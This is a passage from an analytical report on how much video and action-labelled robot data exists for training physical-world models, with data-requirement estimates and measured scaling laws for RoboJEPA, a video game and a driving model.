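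For the first Cosmos dataset, NVIDIA kept between 56,000 and 1.7 million hours, or 0.3% to 8% of the raw footage, depending on average clip length. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that for a later model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA began with more than 6 billion clips and kept about 4%, or some 200 million. Cosmos 3 used 347.7 million clips, about one for every nine source videos. *PAN* (2025), which describes a world model that takes actions as written instructions, reports a higher share, 16.1% of clips, but this left only about 4,500 hours.

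Some of the rejected footage could probably still help a model learn physics. Developers of video generators filter partly for appearance because they want attractive output, but a latent predictor might learn something from a blurred or badly lit video of a falling cup. The Cosmos researchers set a lenient threshold for appearance because they considered appearance less important for robots and vehicles.

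If 4% of the 2.8 billion hours passed filters like NVIDIA's, about 111 million hours would remain, at least 65 times as much as NVIDIA kept for the first Cosmos dataset. The 4% may be too high, since NVIDIA chose its raw footage with robots and vehicles in mind and the average YouTube video is less useful for those purposes. At 39 million tokens an hour, the 111 million hours make 4,300 trillion tokens, more than eight times the text on the indexed web. At Epoch AI's central guess of 22 tokens a second, they make 9 trillion, less than 2% of that text.

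Filtering can't add footage of events that people seldom film. *Cosmos 3* reports that its main training set covers subjects very unevenly, with comparatively little footage of robots, driving and warehouses, and that the model often struggled with physical interactions in those settings. The developers addressed this partly by choosing different footage for the second stage of training, where clips from the general web collection made up only 46% of the video. Specialised clips of robots, driving, human activity and people handling objects made up 43.9%, and the remaining 10.1% showed difficult cases such as fast motion and fine handling.

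They also simulated what they could not find, including collisions, fluids, soft materials, unusual traffic situations and forklifts working near people. Simulated footage can supply any number of rare events, but it is only as accurate as the physics in the simulator. Real examples remain scarce. The developers used just over 24,000 dashcam videos of collisions, near-collisions, hard braking and similar events to train the part of Cosmos 3 that reasons about scenes. Each video was capped at five minutes, so the total is at most about 2,000 hours.

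Copyright and restricted access may further reduce the video available for training. In 2024, Epoch AI's analysts thought copyright was unlikely to reduce the volume of training text by much, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work and large publishers could sell licences. US courts had not settled whether training counts as fair use. Control of video is more concentrated than control of text. In the 2024 count, 8.6 of the 10 trillion seconds are on YouTube, which is owned by Google, a developer of world models. NVIDIA used a mixture of proprietary datasets and publicly available internet video.

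### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun has often argued for learning from video by comparing a young child with a language model. By the age of four, he reckons, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In one version of the calculation, the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second (roughly one byte for each of 2 million nerve fibres), so the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

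A language model that trains on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each reads 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. By this measure, the child has seen about as much in four years as the model has read. In an earlier version of this comparison, LeCun assumed that the optic nerves carry ten times as much data and that the model reads 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, so the child had seen about 50 times as much as the model had read.

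The objection is that most of these raw bytes repeat, because what a child sees at one moment is almost the same as what it saw a tenth of a second earlier. Compressed video at 720p or 1080p takes about 1 gigabyte an hour, according to Epoch AI, so the child's 16,000 hours would come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bytes, a seventh of LeCun's lower figure. NVIDIA's 8×16×16 tokenizer would turn the same hours at 720p into about 0.6 trillion tokens. Each token takes one of 64,000 values and so needs about 2 bytes, which brings the total down to about 1.2 × 10¹² bytes. Counting tokens instead of bytes reverses the result, because the text has 30 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as the video.

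LeCun has replied that repetition is useful, because a system can learn to predict the next moment only if that moment has something in common with the present one. This is a good reason to expect models can learn from video, but it doesn't make the number of bytes a good measure of how much there is to learn.

Hours are a better basis for the comparison. A four-year-old has seen about 16,000 hours, which is as much video as YouTube users upload in about half an hour, and 2.8 billion hours is about 170,000 times as much. Since the child can predict quite well what a pushed cup will do, a shortage of hours probably isn't what holds current models back. Brains may learn more from each hour, and evolution may give children a head start. Children also push, drop and throw things and see what happens, whereas web video rarely comes with labels for the actions taken.

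## How much data with recorded actions exists, and how much is needed

A robot has to predict the effect of every action it might take, including actions that people seldom take on film. A network that trains on video of a child pushing a cup gets only the images. It has no record of the force the child felt, and it can't try a gentler push next time, as the child can.

A network trained only on video learns how scenes usually continue, which is an average over whatever people tend to do:

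P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = Σₐ P(a | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a)

The robot needs the last factor on its own. Suppose 100 clips open with the same view of a hand near a cup at the edge of a table. In 95 of them the person picks the cup up, and in the other five the person knocks it off. From the opening frame, the network will correctly give the cup a 5% chance of falling. The robot needs the chance that the cup falls when knocked, which is 100% here, but the 5% also reflects how rarely people knock cups over. Recordings that include the action let the network learn the two separately.

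Recordings of failed attempts are also scarce. People who film themselves cooking tend to cut out mistakes such as dropping an egg, and robotics developers often throw away recordings of clumsy attempts because a robot trained to imitate them would copy the mistakes. But a world model can learn as much about cause and effect from a dropped egg as from a successfully cracked one. The robot model in *LDA-1B* (2026), which also learns to predict dynamics, gained 10% in fine-tuning by using 30% low-quality recordings, which developers usually discard.

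Even recordings of movement leave out forces. For *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (2026), Dong, Bagchi and colleagues trained versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 on up to 30,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, along with the position of the wearer's hands, arms and camera in every frame. Each model then predicted 1.6-second stretches of 150 new clips, and the researchers measured how well the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. A perfect prediction would score about 0.9. After training on 10,000 hours, a 16-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 for hands but only 0.51 for the objects they handled, and tripling the data raised the object score only to 0.53. In one example, the predicted hands fold a sheet of paper almost exactly as in the real video, but the paper has the wrong shape throughout.

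Dong and colleagues point out that the hand hides the point of contact and that forces are never visible. They tested only models that generate video, so a latent predictor might do better.

### Inferring actions from video

A network can often work out a missing action from what changed between one frame and the next. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, used this idea to build the first of Google DeepMind's Genie models without any action labels. They trained it on 30,000 hours of footage from 2D platform games, which they had filtered from about 244,000 hours. The part that infers actions is called the latent action model, and it works with the rest of Genie as follows:

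1. An encoder receives all the frames so far and also the next frame. It outputs a short array of numbers, the latent action, that describes the change.
2. The model replaces this array with the closest of eight stored arrays, so every step of the video gets one of eight codes.
3. A decoder receives the earlier frames and the codes, but not the next frame, and has to predict the next frame.
4. Training adjusts the encoder, the stored arrays and the decoder to reduce the decoder's error. Eight codes carry only three bits, far too few to describe a picture, so the code has to capture the most important change, such as whether the character jumped or moved left.
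5. A much larger network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the video tokens of the next frame from the earlier tokens and the codes.
6. After training, the developers discard the encoder and decoder. A player picks a code at each step, and the dynamics model predicts the next frame.

Players don't know in advance what each code does, but Bruce and colleagues found that each code had the same effect in different scenes, so players can learn the codes as they would the buttons on a new controller. They also trained a smaller model on robot videos without using the recorded actions, and its codes were consistent too. To control a real robot this way, developers would still need some recordings that pair video with motor commands, but only enough to learn which command matches which code.

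A latent action describes what changed, even if the agent did not cause it. If a dog bumps the table and the cup falls, the code can include the fall, because the encoder receives the next frame. A planner might then choose that code as if the robot could carry it out. Eight codes are also better suited to a game with a few buttons than to a hand. Dong and colleagues used 159 numbers per frame to describe the camera, arms and fingers. A larger set of codes can capture finer movements, but it can also hold more information about the outcome.

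Many developers instead use software that estimates the position of the hands in each frame, and treat the estimates as actions. Deng and Zhou (2026), in *HumanNet*, count a clip as ready for robots if the estimated motion fits a humanoid skeleton to within 15 mm and more than 60% of the frames are valid. A 15 mm tolerance may be too coarse for fine handling. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He does not expect researchers to be able to recover precise 3D motion from ordinary video in the foreseeable future.

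Stricter checks leave much less data. *Ego4WAM* (2026) had about 12,000 hours of first-person video with reliable actions, and another 120,000 or so that were usable only as video.

### Robot hours and human hours

The most exact action labels come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while it records the position of every joint. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts all public robot recordings at about 20,000 hours, even on a generous count. RoboJEPA's training mixture contains 15,022 hours of video, not far below that total. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks is ABC-130K.

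| Robot recordings | As of | Hours | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 2024 | 350 | 564 scenes | Ma and colleagues |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2024 | 2,000–3,000 | 60 pooled datasets, 22 types of robot | Ma and colleagues |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 | 100 robots, 217 tasks, 106 scenes | Ma and colleagues |
| ABC-130K | 2026 | 3,500 | Task demonstrations | Understanding AI |
| Physical Intelligence (private) | 2024 | Over 10,000 | Seven types of robot | Ma and colleagues |
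| Ambi Robotics (private) | 2025 | About 193,000 | Parcel sorting | Goldberg |

Goldberg reports 22 years of data for Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. The last row gives this in hours, at 8,766 hours a year. The company's machines recorded the data while sorting more than 100 million parcels, which works out to about seven seconds per parcel.

Recordings of people total far more hours. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the robotics company had 270,000 hours of "real-world manipulation trajectories" and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. The recordings came from low-cost devices that people wore while they worked. Generalist explained in April 2026 that the base models of GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, trained on no robot data. Readers of the 2025 announcement could easily mistake the total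 for robot data, because the announcement compares it with the largest robotics datasets.

Other developers have collected data in similar ways. Xiaomi's researchers collected the data for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* with hand-held grippers that record hand movements. Reka paid people to film their household routines. *Egocentric-100K* shows manual labour filmed with head-mounted cameras, at a resolution of only 456 by 256 pixels. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) provides the first tenth of a planned 100,000 hours of skilled work such as bricklaying and watch repair. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video. According to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the action labels are estimated from wrist positions and grasp signals, and the company designed, ran and scored its own tests.

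| Human recordings | As of | Hours | How actions are known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 2022 | 3,670 | Mostly video only | Amirian and colleagues |
| Egocentric-100K | 2025 | 100,405 | Video only | *Egocentric-100K* |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | Wearable devices | Generalist |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Wearable devices | Generalist |
| HumanNet | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | Estimated from video | Deng and Zhou |
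| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | Over 1,000,000 | Estimated from video | Dyna Robotics |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2026 | Over 100,000 | Hand-held grippers | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| RekaDaily-10k | 2026 | 10,865 | Video only | Reka |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | November 2026 | 10,124 | Video, head-motion sensors and written descriptions | Amirian and colleagues |

These rows do not add up to a total, because GEN-1's data include GEN-0's and HumanNet draws partly on existing datasets.

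Researchers disagree on how much robot data an hour of human video can replace. Deng and Zhou found that pretraining a robot model on 1,000 hours of first-person video worked about as well as using 100 hours of robot data, or slightly better, which suggests a ratio of ten to one. Ma and colleagues compared 5,000 hours of each and found that human video worked better, especially on unfamiliar tasks, where adding robot data soon stopped helping. Their abstract reports the advantage as a 24% lower prediction error, but the body of the paper gives 24% as the improvement over a model with neither kind of pretraining, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

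Both comparisons ended with further training on real robots (1,500 recordings for Ma and colleagues), so the human video did not remove the need for robot data. Both also measured how well a model chooses actions, which is not quite the same as how well it predicts their effects.

### Goldberg's and Paxton's estimates

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the data used to train a large language model. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of in 2025 held about one year of recordings, which had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as a language model's would take about 100,000 years.

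He does not print the conversion from words to years, but it is easy to reconstruct. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, day and night, gets through

100,000 × 525,960 × 250 ≈ 13 trillion words

in 100,000 years (a year has 525,960 minutes). At 1.4 tokens per word, that is about 18 trillion tokens, a realistic training set for a language model of the time. In hours, 100,000 years is about 877 million.

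Data collection has sped up since. Generalist collects 10,000 hours a week, though these are hours of human work. At that rate, reaching the target of 877 million hours (about 100,000 years) would take about 1,700 years. Unlabelled video already exceeds the target, since Epoch AI puts web video at 2.8 billion hours (about 320,000 years). Goldberg puts YouTube at only 35,000 years, but he does not count it as robot data because it lacks the motor commands.

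The roboticist Chris Paxton starts from tokens. In It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, he takes as his target the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta. His robot records 10 frames a second, and he counts only one useful token per frame because successive frames are so alike. Working without a break, the robot would need

2 × 10¹² / (10 × 31,557,600) ≈ 6,340 years

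Paxton's own figure is 6,377 robot-years. He multiplies it by ten, because no robot collects useful data every second of the day, and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years, or about 614 million hours.

Paxton thinks a large company could close this gap. He assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, ten years of simulated data for every year of robot data, and another ten years of human video:

70,000 / 1,000 / 10 / 10 = 0.7 years

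Dividing by ten twice is valid only if simulation and human video multiply each other's value, which Paxton acknowledges may be false. If a year of either counts as one more year of data, each year of robot data comes with 20 years of other data, and the fleet needs 70,000 / (1,000 × 21), or about 3.3 years. If neither can replace robot data, the fleet needs 70 years.

The two estimates of how much data is needed, 877 million and 614 million hours, are similar largely by coincidence. Goldberg's figure implies about nine times as many tokens as Paxton's, at roughly six tokens a second instead of one. The estimate again depends mostly on how tokens are counted. If each frame makes 300 tokens, as in RoboJEPA, a single robot recording 10 frames a second without a break would reach 2 trillion tokens in about 21 years. Ambi Robotics has already recorded more than 21 years of data, but all of it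 shows robots handling parcels.

### Whether robots need as much data as language models

Goldberg and Paxton both take their target from language models rather than deriving it from what a robot has to learn. In a UC Berkeley News interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg argues that robots will need much more data than language models because their task is more complex. But a language model also has to learn names, dates, dozens of languages and a vast number of facts that are irrelevant to whether a cup will fall. By Goldberg's measure, the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has had less than two years of data.

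Recent models have needed little robot data after training on other material. DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of play data. Generalist reports that GEN-1 reached an average success rate of 99% on a set of tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, with about one hour of robot data for each. Models trained from scratch on the same tasks averaged 19%. The company chose the tasks and says that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried. Success on individual tasks also falls far short of predicting the effect of any action in any kitchen. Still, these results suggest that data with recorded actions can be a small part of the total.

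The results of Dong and colleagues give another reason to doubt the target. The object scores in their experiment were levelling off, and a curve fitted to them flattens out at 0.565, far below a usable level. If that curve holds, 877 million hours of the same kind of recording would not be enough, because the recordings don't capture the forces and hidden surfaces that determine what an object does.

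The variety of the data also seems to matter more than the number of hours recorded. Amirian and colleagues cite research in which robots kept getting better in new surroundings as the training data covered more environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Generalist also found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. A target for robot data should therefore include the number of kitchens, tools and materials covered, which Goldberg's and Paxton's figures leave out.

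### Teleoperation and simulation

Goldberg says in the interview that teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work gives eight hours of data. DROID's 50 collectors spent 12 months gathering 350 hours of data, an average of seven hours each. If an operator records 2,000 hours a year, recording 877 million hours would take about 440,000 operators a year.

Each operator also needs a robot. Ma and colleagues estimate that even a low-cost station costs about $20,000. Paxton guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year would cost about $1 billion. At that rate, Goldberg's 100,000 robot-years would cost $100 billion, although reusing the robots could lower the total. Operators often can't feel what the robot touches, so they move clumsily. Only a fraction of what they record is useful, according to the newsletter Construction Physics.

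Simulation is far cheaper, and the program can record every force and action in the scene. It works well for walking. Understanding AI describes how Figure trained a virtual copy of its humanoid robot to walk by trial and error, then loaded the resulting model onto the real robot, which could walk too. Construction Physics reports that OpenAI used the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience to teach a robotic hand a single task, solving a Rubik's Cube. That is more than a tenth of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

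Handling objects is harder to simulate, because the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes across a surface. Developers try to get around this with domain randomisation. They cannot measure the friction of every table, so they vary it at random in the simulator and hope the real value falls within the range. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used large-scale randomisation to generate 5,704 hours of simulated object handling in 94,200 environments. A real robot trained on this data could put an apple on a plate, but the researchers did not attempt tight insertions or soft materials such as cloth and rope. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, expects that enough variety in simulation will let robots adapt to the real world, but most of the experts Understanding AI spoke to were less optimistic.

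Dong and colleagues note that developers want world models to learn physics from recordings partly because conventional simulators handle contact, friction and deformation badly. Simulated data are therefore least accurate for the interactions where real data are most needed. Dong and colleagues suggest combining simulated and real data, since a simulator can supply exact forces and hidden shapes that cameras do not record.

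A 2017 experiment gives some support to Paxton's idea that different kinds of data can multiply each other's value. Researchers trained a virtual robot to hammer a nail by trial and error, which took about 50 hours even with rewards for partial progress. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours.

### What a working fleet would record

Robots that do paid work could record data as a by-product. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots and each records 20 hours a day:

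10,000 × 20 × 365 = 73 million hours a year

This fleet would take 12 years to collect Goldberg's 877 million hours and a little over eight to collect Paxton's 614 million. If every hour were useful, it would take nine months to collect the amount Paxton estimated before he multiplied by ten.

Manufacturers could build such a fleet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), another report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from a small base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The main limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Current reducer output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids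 a year.

A fleet of 500,000 robots recording 20 hours a day would record 3.65 billion hours in a year, more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the video on the web. Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable if demand surged at the end of 2027.

Most of these hours would be repetitive. Paxton notes that more than four million industrial robots were already at work in 2023, but they repeat the same few movements in the same place. Goldberg says companies save little of what they record. By contrast, the first release of HubEgo-100K has 10,124 hours from 15,548 environments, an average of 39 minutes in each. Two robots working 20 hours a day would record more hours than that in a year, but in only two places. Even the whole fleet of 10,000, with each robot at its own site, would cover fewer environments than that release.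 If each robot met most of what was new at its site in the first 100 hours, only 1 million of the 73 million hours would add much, about as many as Dyna Robotics already has from human video.

Developers also face what Pathak calls a "chicken-and-egg problem". Customers won't pay for robots that can't yet do useful work, but developers need data from robots in use to make them useful. Ambi Robotics and the self-driving car company Waymo got around this by starting with a narrow job and having people step in when the machine fails.

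Repetitive work does produce recordings of failures along with the robot's actions, which web video lacks. Goldberg says Ambi's robots drop a package a few times an hour. At three drops an hour, Ambi's 193,000 hours of data would contain about 580,000 drops.

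## Measured scaling laws for world models

Collecting another million hours of recordings is worthwhile only if training on them improves a model's predictions. Scaling laws measure the size of that improvement, but researchers have fitted far fewer of them for world models than for language models.

### Early evidence from a video game

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, looked for scaling laws in recordings of Bleeding Edge, a video game in which two teams of four fight each other. With the developer's support, they compiled 8.6 years of play (about 75,000 hours), including the picture and the players' controller inputs. That is nearly four times the total of all public robot recordings. They needed this much data because training repeatedly on the same footage changes the effect of scale.

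Each model received earlier frames and actions as tokens and predicted the tokens of the next frame. Prediction error fell as a power law in compute (C), as it does for text, but the compute-optimal split between model size and data depended on the tokenizer. At 256 tokens per frame, the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.51, close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. At 540 tokens per frame, the exponents were 0.62 and 0.37.

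With 1,000 times as much compute, a developer using 256 tokens per frame should make the model about 30 times larger and train it on 34 times as many tokens. A developer using 540 tokens per frame should make the model 72 times larger but train it on only 13 times as many tokens, which cuts the number of tokens per parameter by a factor of more than five. A fixed ratio such as 20 tokens per parameter therefore can't hold for every video tokenizer.

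The exponent for model size also depended on the task, the architecture and the fitting method. Under one fitting method, it was 0.78 for predicting frames at 540 tokens each, but only 0.32 for predicting the player's next action from the same tokens. When a single array of numbers replaced the 540 tokens, the exponent for predicting actions rose to 0.47. Another fitting method gave 0.62 instead of 0.78 for the same frame-predicting models. Pearce and colleagues prefer 0.62 because that method makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the training curves.

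### How Meta measured RoboJEPA

Scaling exponents measured on a video game may not carry over to real objects, because the game follows rules that programmers wrote. Zholus and colleagues measured scaling more directly with RoboJEPA, Meta's latent predictor, which they trained in eight sizes from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 9.5 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

The training data contain 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Several cameras often filmed the same movement, so the video covers only 6,692 hours of robot activity. More than half of the video comes from one source, AgiBot World. The researchers scaled up only the part of the system that predicts. The encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, was the same in every run and was not trained on the robot data.

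The test used about 1,000 recorded episodes from scenes that were not in the training data. The model received one moment from two cameras, along with the actions the robot went on to take, and made a rollout of nine steps. The error L is the average absolute difference between the numbers in the predicted latent descriptions and those the encoder produced from the real frames. It has no simple physical meaning, so an error of 0.2 can't be converted into centimetres.

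They did this for two test sets. One contains recordings of a real robot arm from DROID, which supplied 138 hours of the action data, and the other comes from RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. At each level of compute, they kept the lowest error any model size achieved, then fitted curves to those points.

### Two laws that disagree about the future

The simplest curve is an ordinary power law plus an irreducible error. For DROID the fit is

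L(C) = 0.182 + 108.8 × C^(−0.151)

and for RoboCasa

L(C) = 0.075 + 23.2 × C^(−0.103)

The term that depends on C is the reducible error. To halve it, compute has to grow by a factor k for which k^0.151 = 2, so

k = 2^(1/0.151) ≈ 99

Each halving of the reducible error takes about 100 times as much compute on DROID and about 840 times as much on RoboCasa.

Zholus and colleagues got a better fit from what they call a second-order power law, in which the exponent itself changes with compute. For DROID it is

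L(C) = 0.218 + 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ × C^(1.91 − 0.02308 ln C)

and for RoboCasa

L(C) = 0.1709 + 1.66 × 10⁻¹⁷ × C^(1.761 − 0.02105 ln C)

On a chart with logarithmic axes, the reducible error follows a straight line under the simple law and a downward-bending curve under the second-order law. Near 10²² FLOP, the second-order law for DROID has a slope of about −0.43, so halving the reducible error takes only about five times as much compute. The irreducible error is also higher under this law, so much less of the remaining error is reducible.

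The table applies both laws to DROID. The values are approximate because they use the rounded constants above.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error, simple law | Error, second-order law |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.286 | 0.288 |
| 10²¹ | 0.255 | 0.256 |
| 10²² | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 9.5 × 10²² (largest run) | 0.219 | 0.223 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.208 | 0.219 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.195 | 0.218 |

The two laws are almost indistinguishable up to 10²² FLOP, but their predictions beyond the largest run lead to opposite investment decisions. The simple law predicts that 100 times as much compute as the largest run would cut the total error by about 8%, and that further compute would keep reducing it. The second-order law predicts a cut of about 2%, with no noticeable improvement from any amount of further compute.

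The researchers chose between the laws by fitting each to the models of up to 2 billion parameters and then forecasting the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. The simple law's forecasts were off by an average of 0.0020 on DROID and 0.0037 on RoboCasa. The second-order law's were off by 0.0006 and 0.0014, so it is better for predicting the error of the next model size up.

The test is a much weaker guide to the effect of 100 times the compute. The simple law was also close, missing by 0.0020, or only about 1% of the error. The test covered only a fourfold increase in model size. The researchers also used the two largest models to choose the law, so they have no larger model left to check it on.

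The second-order formula also fails outside the range of the data. Below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, it implies that a model trained with less compute would make smaller errors, which is absurd. The formula fits the measured range well, but its derivation gives no basis for extrapolating beyond it.

The estimated irreducible error depends heavily on the formula, ranging from 0.098 to 0.218 for the same set of training runs. A third type of curve put it at about 0.2 for DROID, close to the second-order law's estimate. A fourth, which treats model size and data separately, has a constant term of only 0.098, but it forecast the larger models less accurately than the second-order law did.

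### What sets the floor

Much of the 0.218 floor comes from the researchers' choices, so it isn't the point at which the physical world stops being predictable. Some of it probably reflects real uncertainty, because the model starts from a single moment, which doesn't reveal how heavy an object is or what lies outside the cameras' view, and it has to give one answer rather than a range of outcomes.

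The clearest evidence is that the researchers lowered the irreducible error without any new data. In the original recipe, the model trained on two-step rollouts, although the test required nine steps. For the last phase of training, the researchers lengthened the rollouts to ten steps and added higher-resolution images. At 8 billion parameters, each training step then took 3.3 times as much compute. The extra compute per step wasn't worthwhile in small training runs, but beyond roughly 5 × 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP the new recipe gave a lower error for the same total compute. The fitted irreducible error also fell on both test sets. Since the rollouts and the resolution changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

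So the scaling law that showed almost no room for improvement applied to only one training recipe. A developer who relied on it would have expected little further gain, but a different recipe soon improved the results.

The error also depends on the encoder, because it is the distance between two sets of numbers that the encoder defines. If the encoder leaves out the tilt of a cup, a model can reach a very low error without predicting the tilt. The project began with an older encoder, V-JEPA 2, but the predictor often collapsed beyond a certain size, and adding data often made training unstable. Switching to V-JEPA 2.1 fixed this, although it scores lower on a test of intuitive physics (58.8% compared with 66.0%). V-JEPA 2.1 is much better at judging depth and outlining objects, and Zholus and colleagues suspect that a robot's world model needs this spatial detail most, but they did not test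 the idea in a controlled comparison.

The third influence is the data. The researchers say their fits are already close to data saturation because the models trained on the same recordings several times. They expect further progress to need more varied interaction data rather than more parameters alone. One of their appendices calls the runs single-epoch, meaning one pass over the data, but their own figures imply many passes. If the 8-billion-parameter model had the largest run, it trained for 95,000 to 310,000 steps, depending on how many used the more compute-intensive recipe. Each step covers 512 clips of 16 frames. At an assumed five frames a second, the run covered 43,000 to 140,000 hours of robot activity, or 6 to 21 passes over the 6,692 hours available.

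RoboJEPA's largest models seem to have nearly exhausted their data at 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of language models. This matters for the argument that data is plentiful and model size is the obstacle. However, the data they nearly exhausted was action-labelled robot data, which is far scarcer than web video.

### The compute at which skills appeared

A lower error is useful only if it lets a robot do more. Zholus and colleagues built four tasks in the simulated kitchens, each meant to isolate one skill. They used every model to plan actions toward a goal image, re-planning after each action.

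| Task | Training compute at which the skill appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target position | About 10²⁰ |
| Move an object that the gripper already holds | About 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reach around an appliance that blocks the way | About 10²¹, levelling off near 10²² |
| Push an object across the counter | About 10²² |

The order of these skills makes sense because reaching a target in open space requires a world model to predict only the robot's arm. Going around a coffee machine also requires a model of where fixed objects are, and pushing a bag of flour requires a model of how a separate object responds to contact. Pushing the bag took about 100 times as much compute as reaching the target.

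The pushing test was lenient, however. The target was only 10 to 15 cm away, roughly straight ahead of the robot, and an attempt counted as a success if the object moved towards the target at all. 10²² FLOP is therefore the compute at which the models began to learn that pushing moves things, and it is a poor guide to the compute needed to push a cup to a chosen spot.

Long-rollout training was also decisive on the harder tasks. With the original recipe, results on the blocked reach correlated only loosely with compute, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. After long-rollout training, results improved steadily with compute, although models below 300 million parameters still tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

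The researchers then tried the models on a real robot arm, with a photograph of the finished task as the goal and no extra training for each task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded completely.

| Parameters | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
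| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Performance generally improves with model size, but unevenly, and on the hardest task the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 8-billion one. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. The table shows the longest training run for each size, so it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of compute.

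Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which outputs actions directly, succeeded at picking and placing 53% of the time but never completed a lift. It worked from written instructions and had extra training on DROID, so the comparison is rough.

The robot results show that a model can have a low prediction error and still be unreliable. Under the second-order law for the original recipe, the error at the largest run's compute is only about 2% above the floor, the error that would remain at any scale. Yet the best model fails a third of its grasps and nearly three-quarters of its attempts to pick something up and place it. The planner causes some of these failures, because it tries out random movements and can't rotate the gripper. But if the floor is real for this kind of training, more compute alone won't bring the success rate close to 99%.

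### 5,500 hours of driving

Developers of driving models have a similar shortage of data. Recordings are expensive, and privacy laws keep developers from collecting them freely from the web. In *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how much models could learn from a fixed collection of about 5,500 hours of video from 28 countries. They used only the front camera's video, cut the training portion into about 6.3 million clips of 2.5 seconds, and trained diffusion models from scratch to continue a clip from its first frame.

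The scaling experiments covered 11 model sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, in more than 200 runs. The researchers then trained one model with 9 billion parameters. The models in the scaling experiments received no actions, so the results describe a video generator rather than an action-conditioned simulator.

They fitted separate laws for model size, for training exposure (the number of clips a model sees, counting repeats) and for compute. With exposure fixed at 10 million clips, the law for model size is

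L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041 × N^(−0.2125)

where N is in millions of parameters. For exposure at a fixed model size, the exponent averaged 0.74 and showed no trend with size. The law for compute, with C in units of 10¹² FLOP, is

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955 × C^(−0.154)

Besnier and colleagues conclude that a developer with enough compute should still increase model size, although the exponents seem to favour longer training. Halving the error that a larger model can remove takes 26 times as many parameters, while halving the error that longer training can remove takes only about 2.6 times as much exposure. But longer training has less error left to remove. After 10 million clips, the 1.1-billion-parameter model was only about 0.005 above the error it would reach with unlimited training, whereas the law for model size leaves about 0.023 to gain from larger models.

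Under the compute law, halving the reducible error takes about 89 times as much compute, close to the 99 times under RoboJEPA's simple law. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the errors measure different things and each exponent depends on the irreducible error fitted with it.

The 9-billion-parameter model was eight times the size of the largest model used to fit the compute law. The law predicted an error of 0.0753 for it after about 10 million clips. The measured error after 12 million clips was 0.0781, so the prediction was 3.6% below the measured error.

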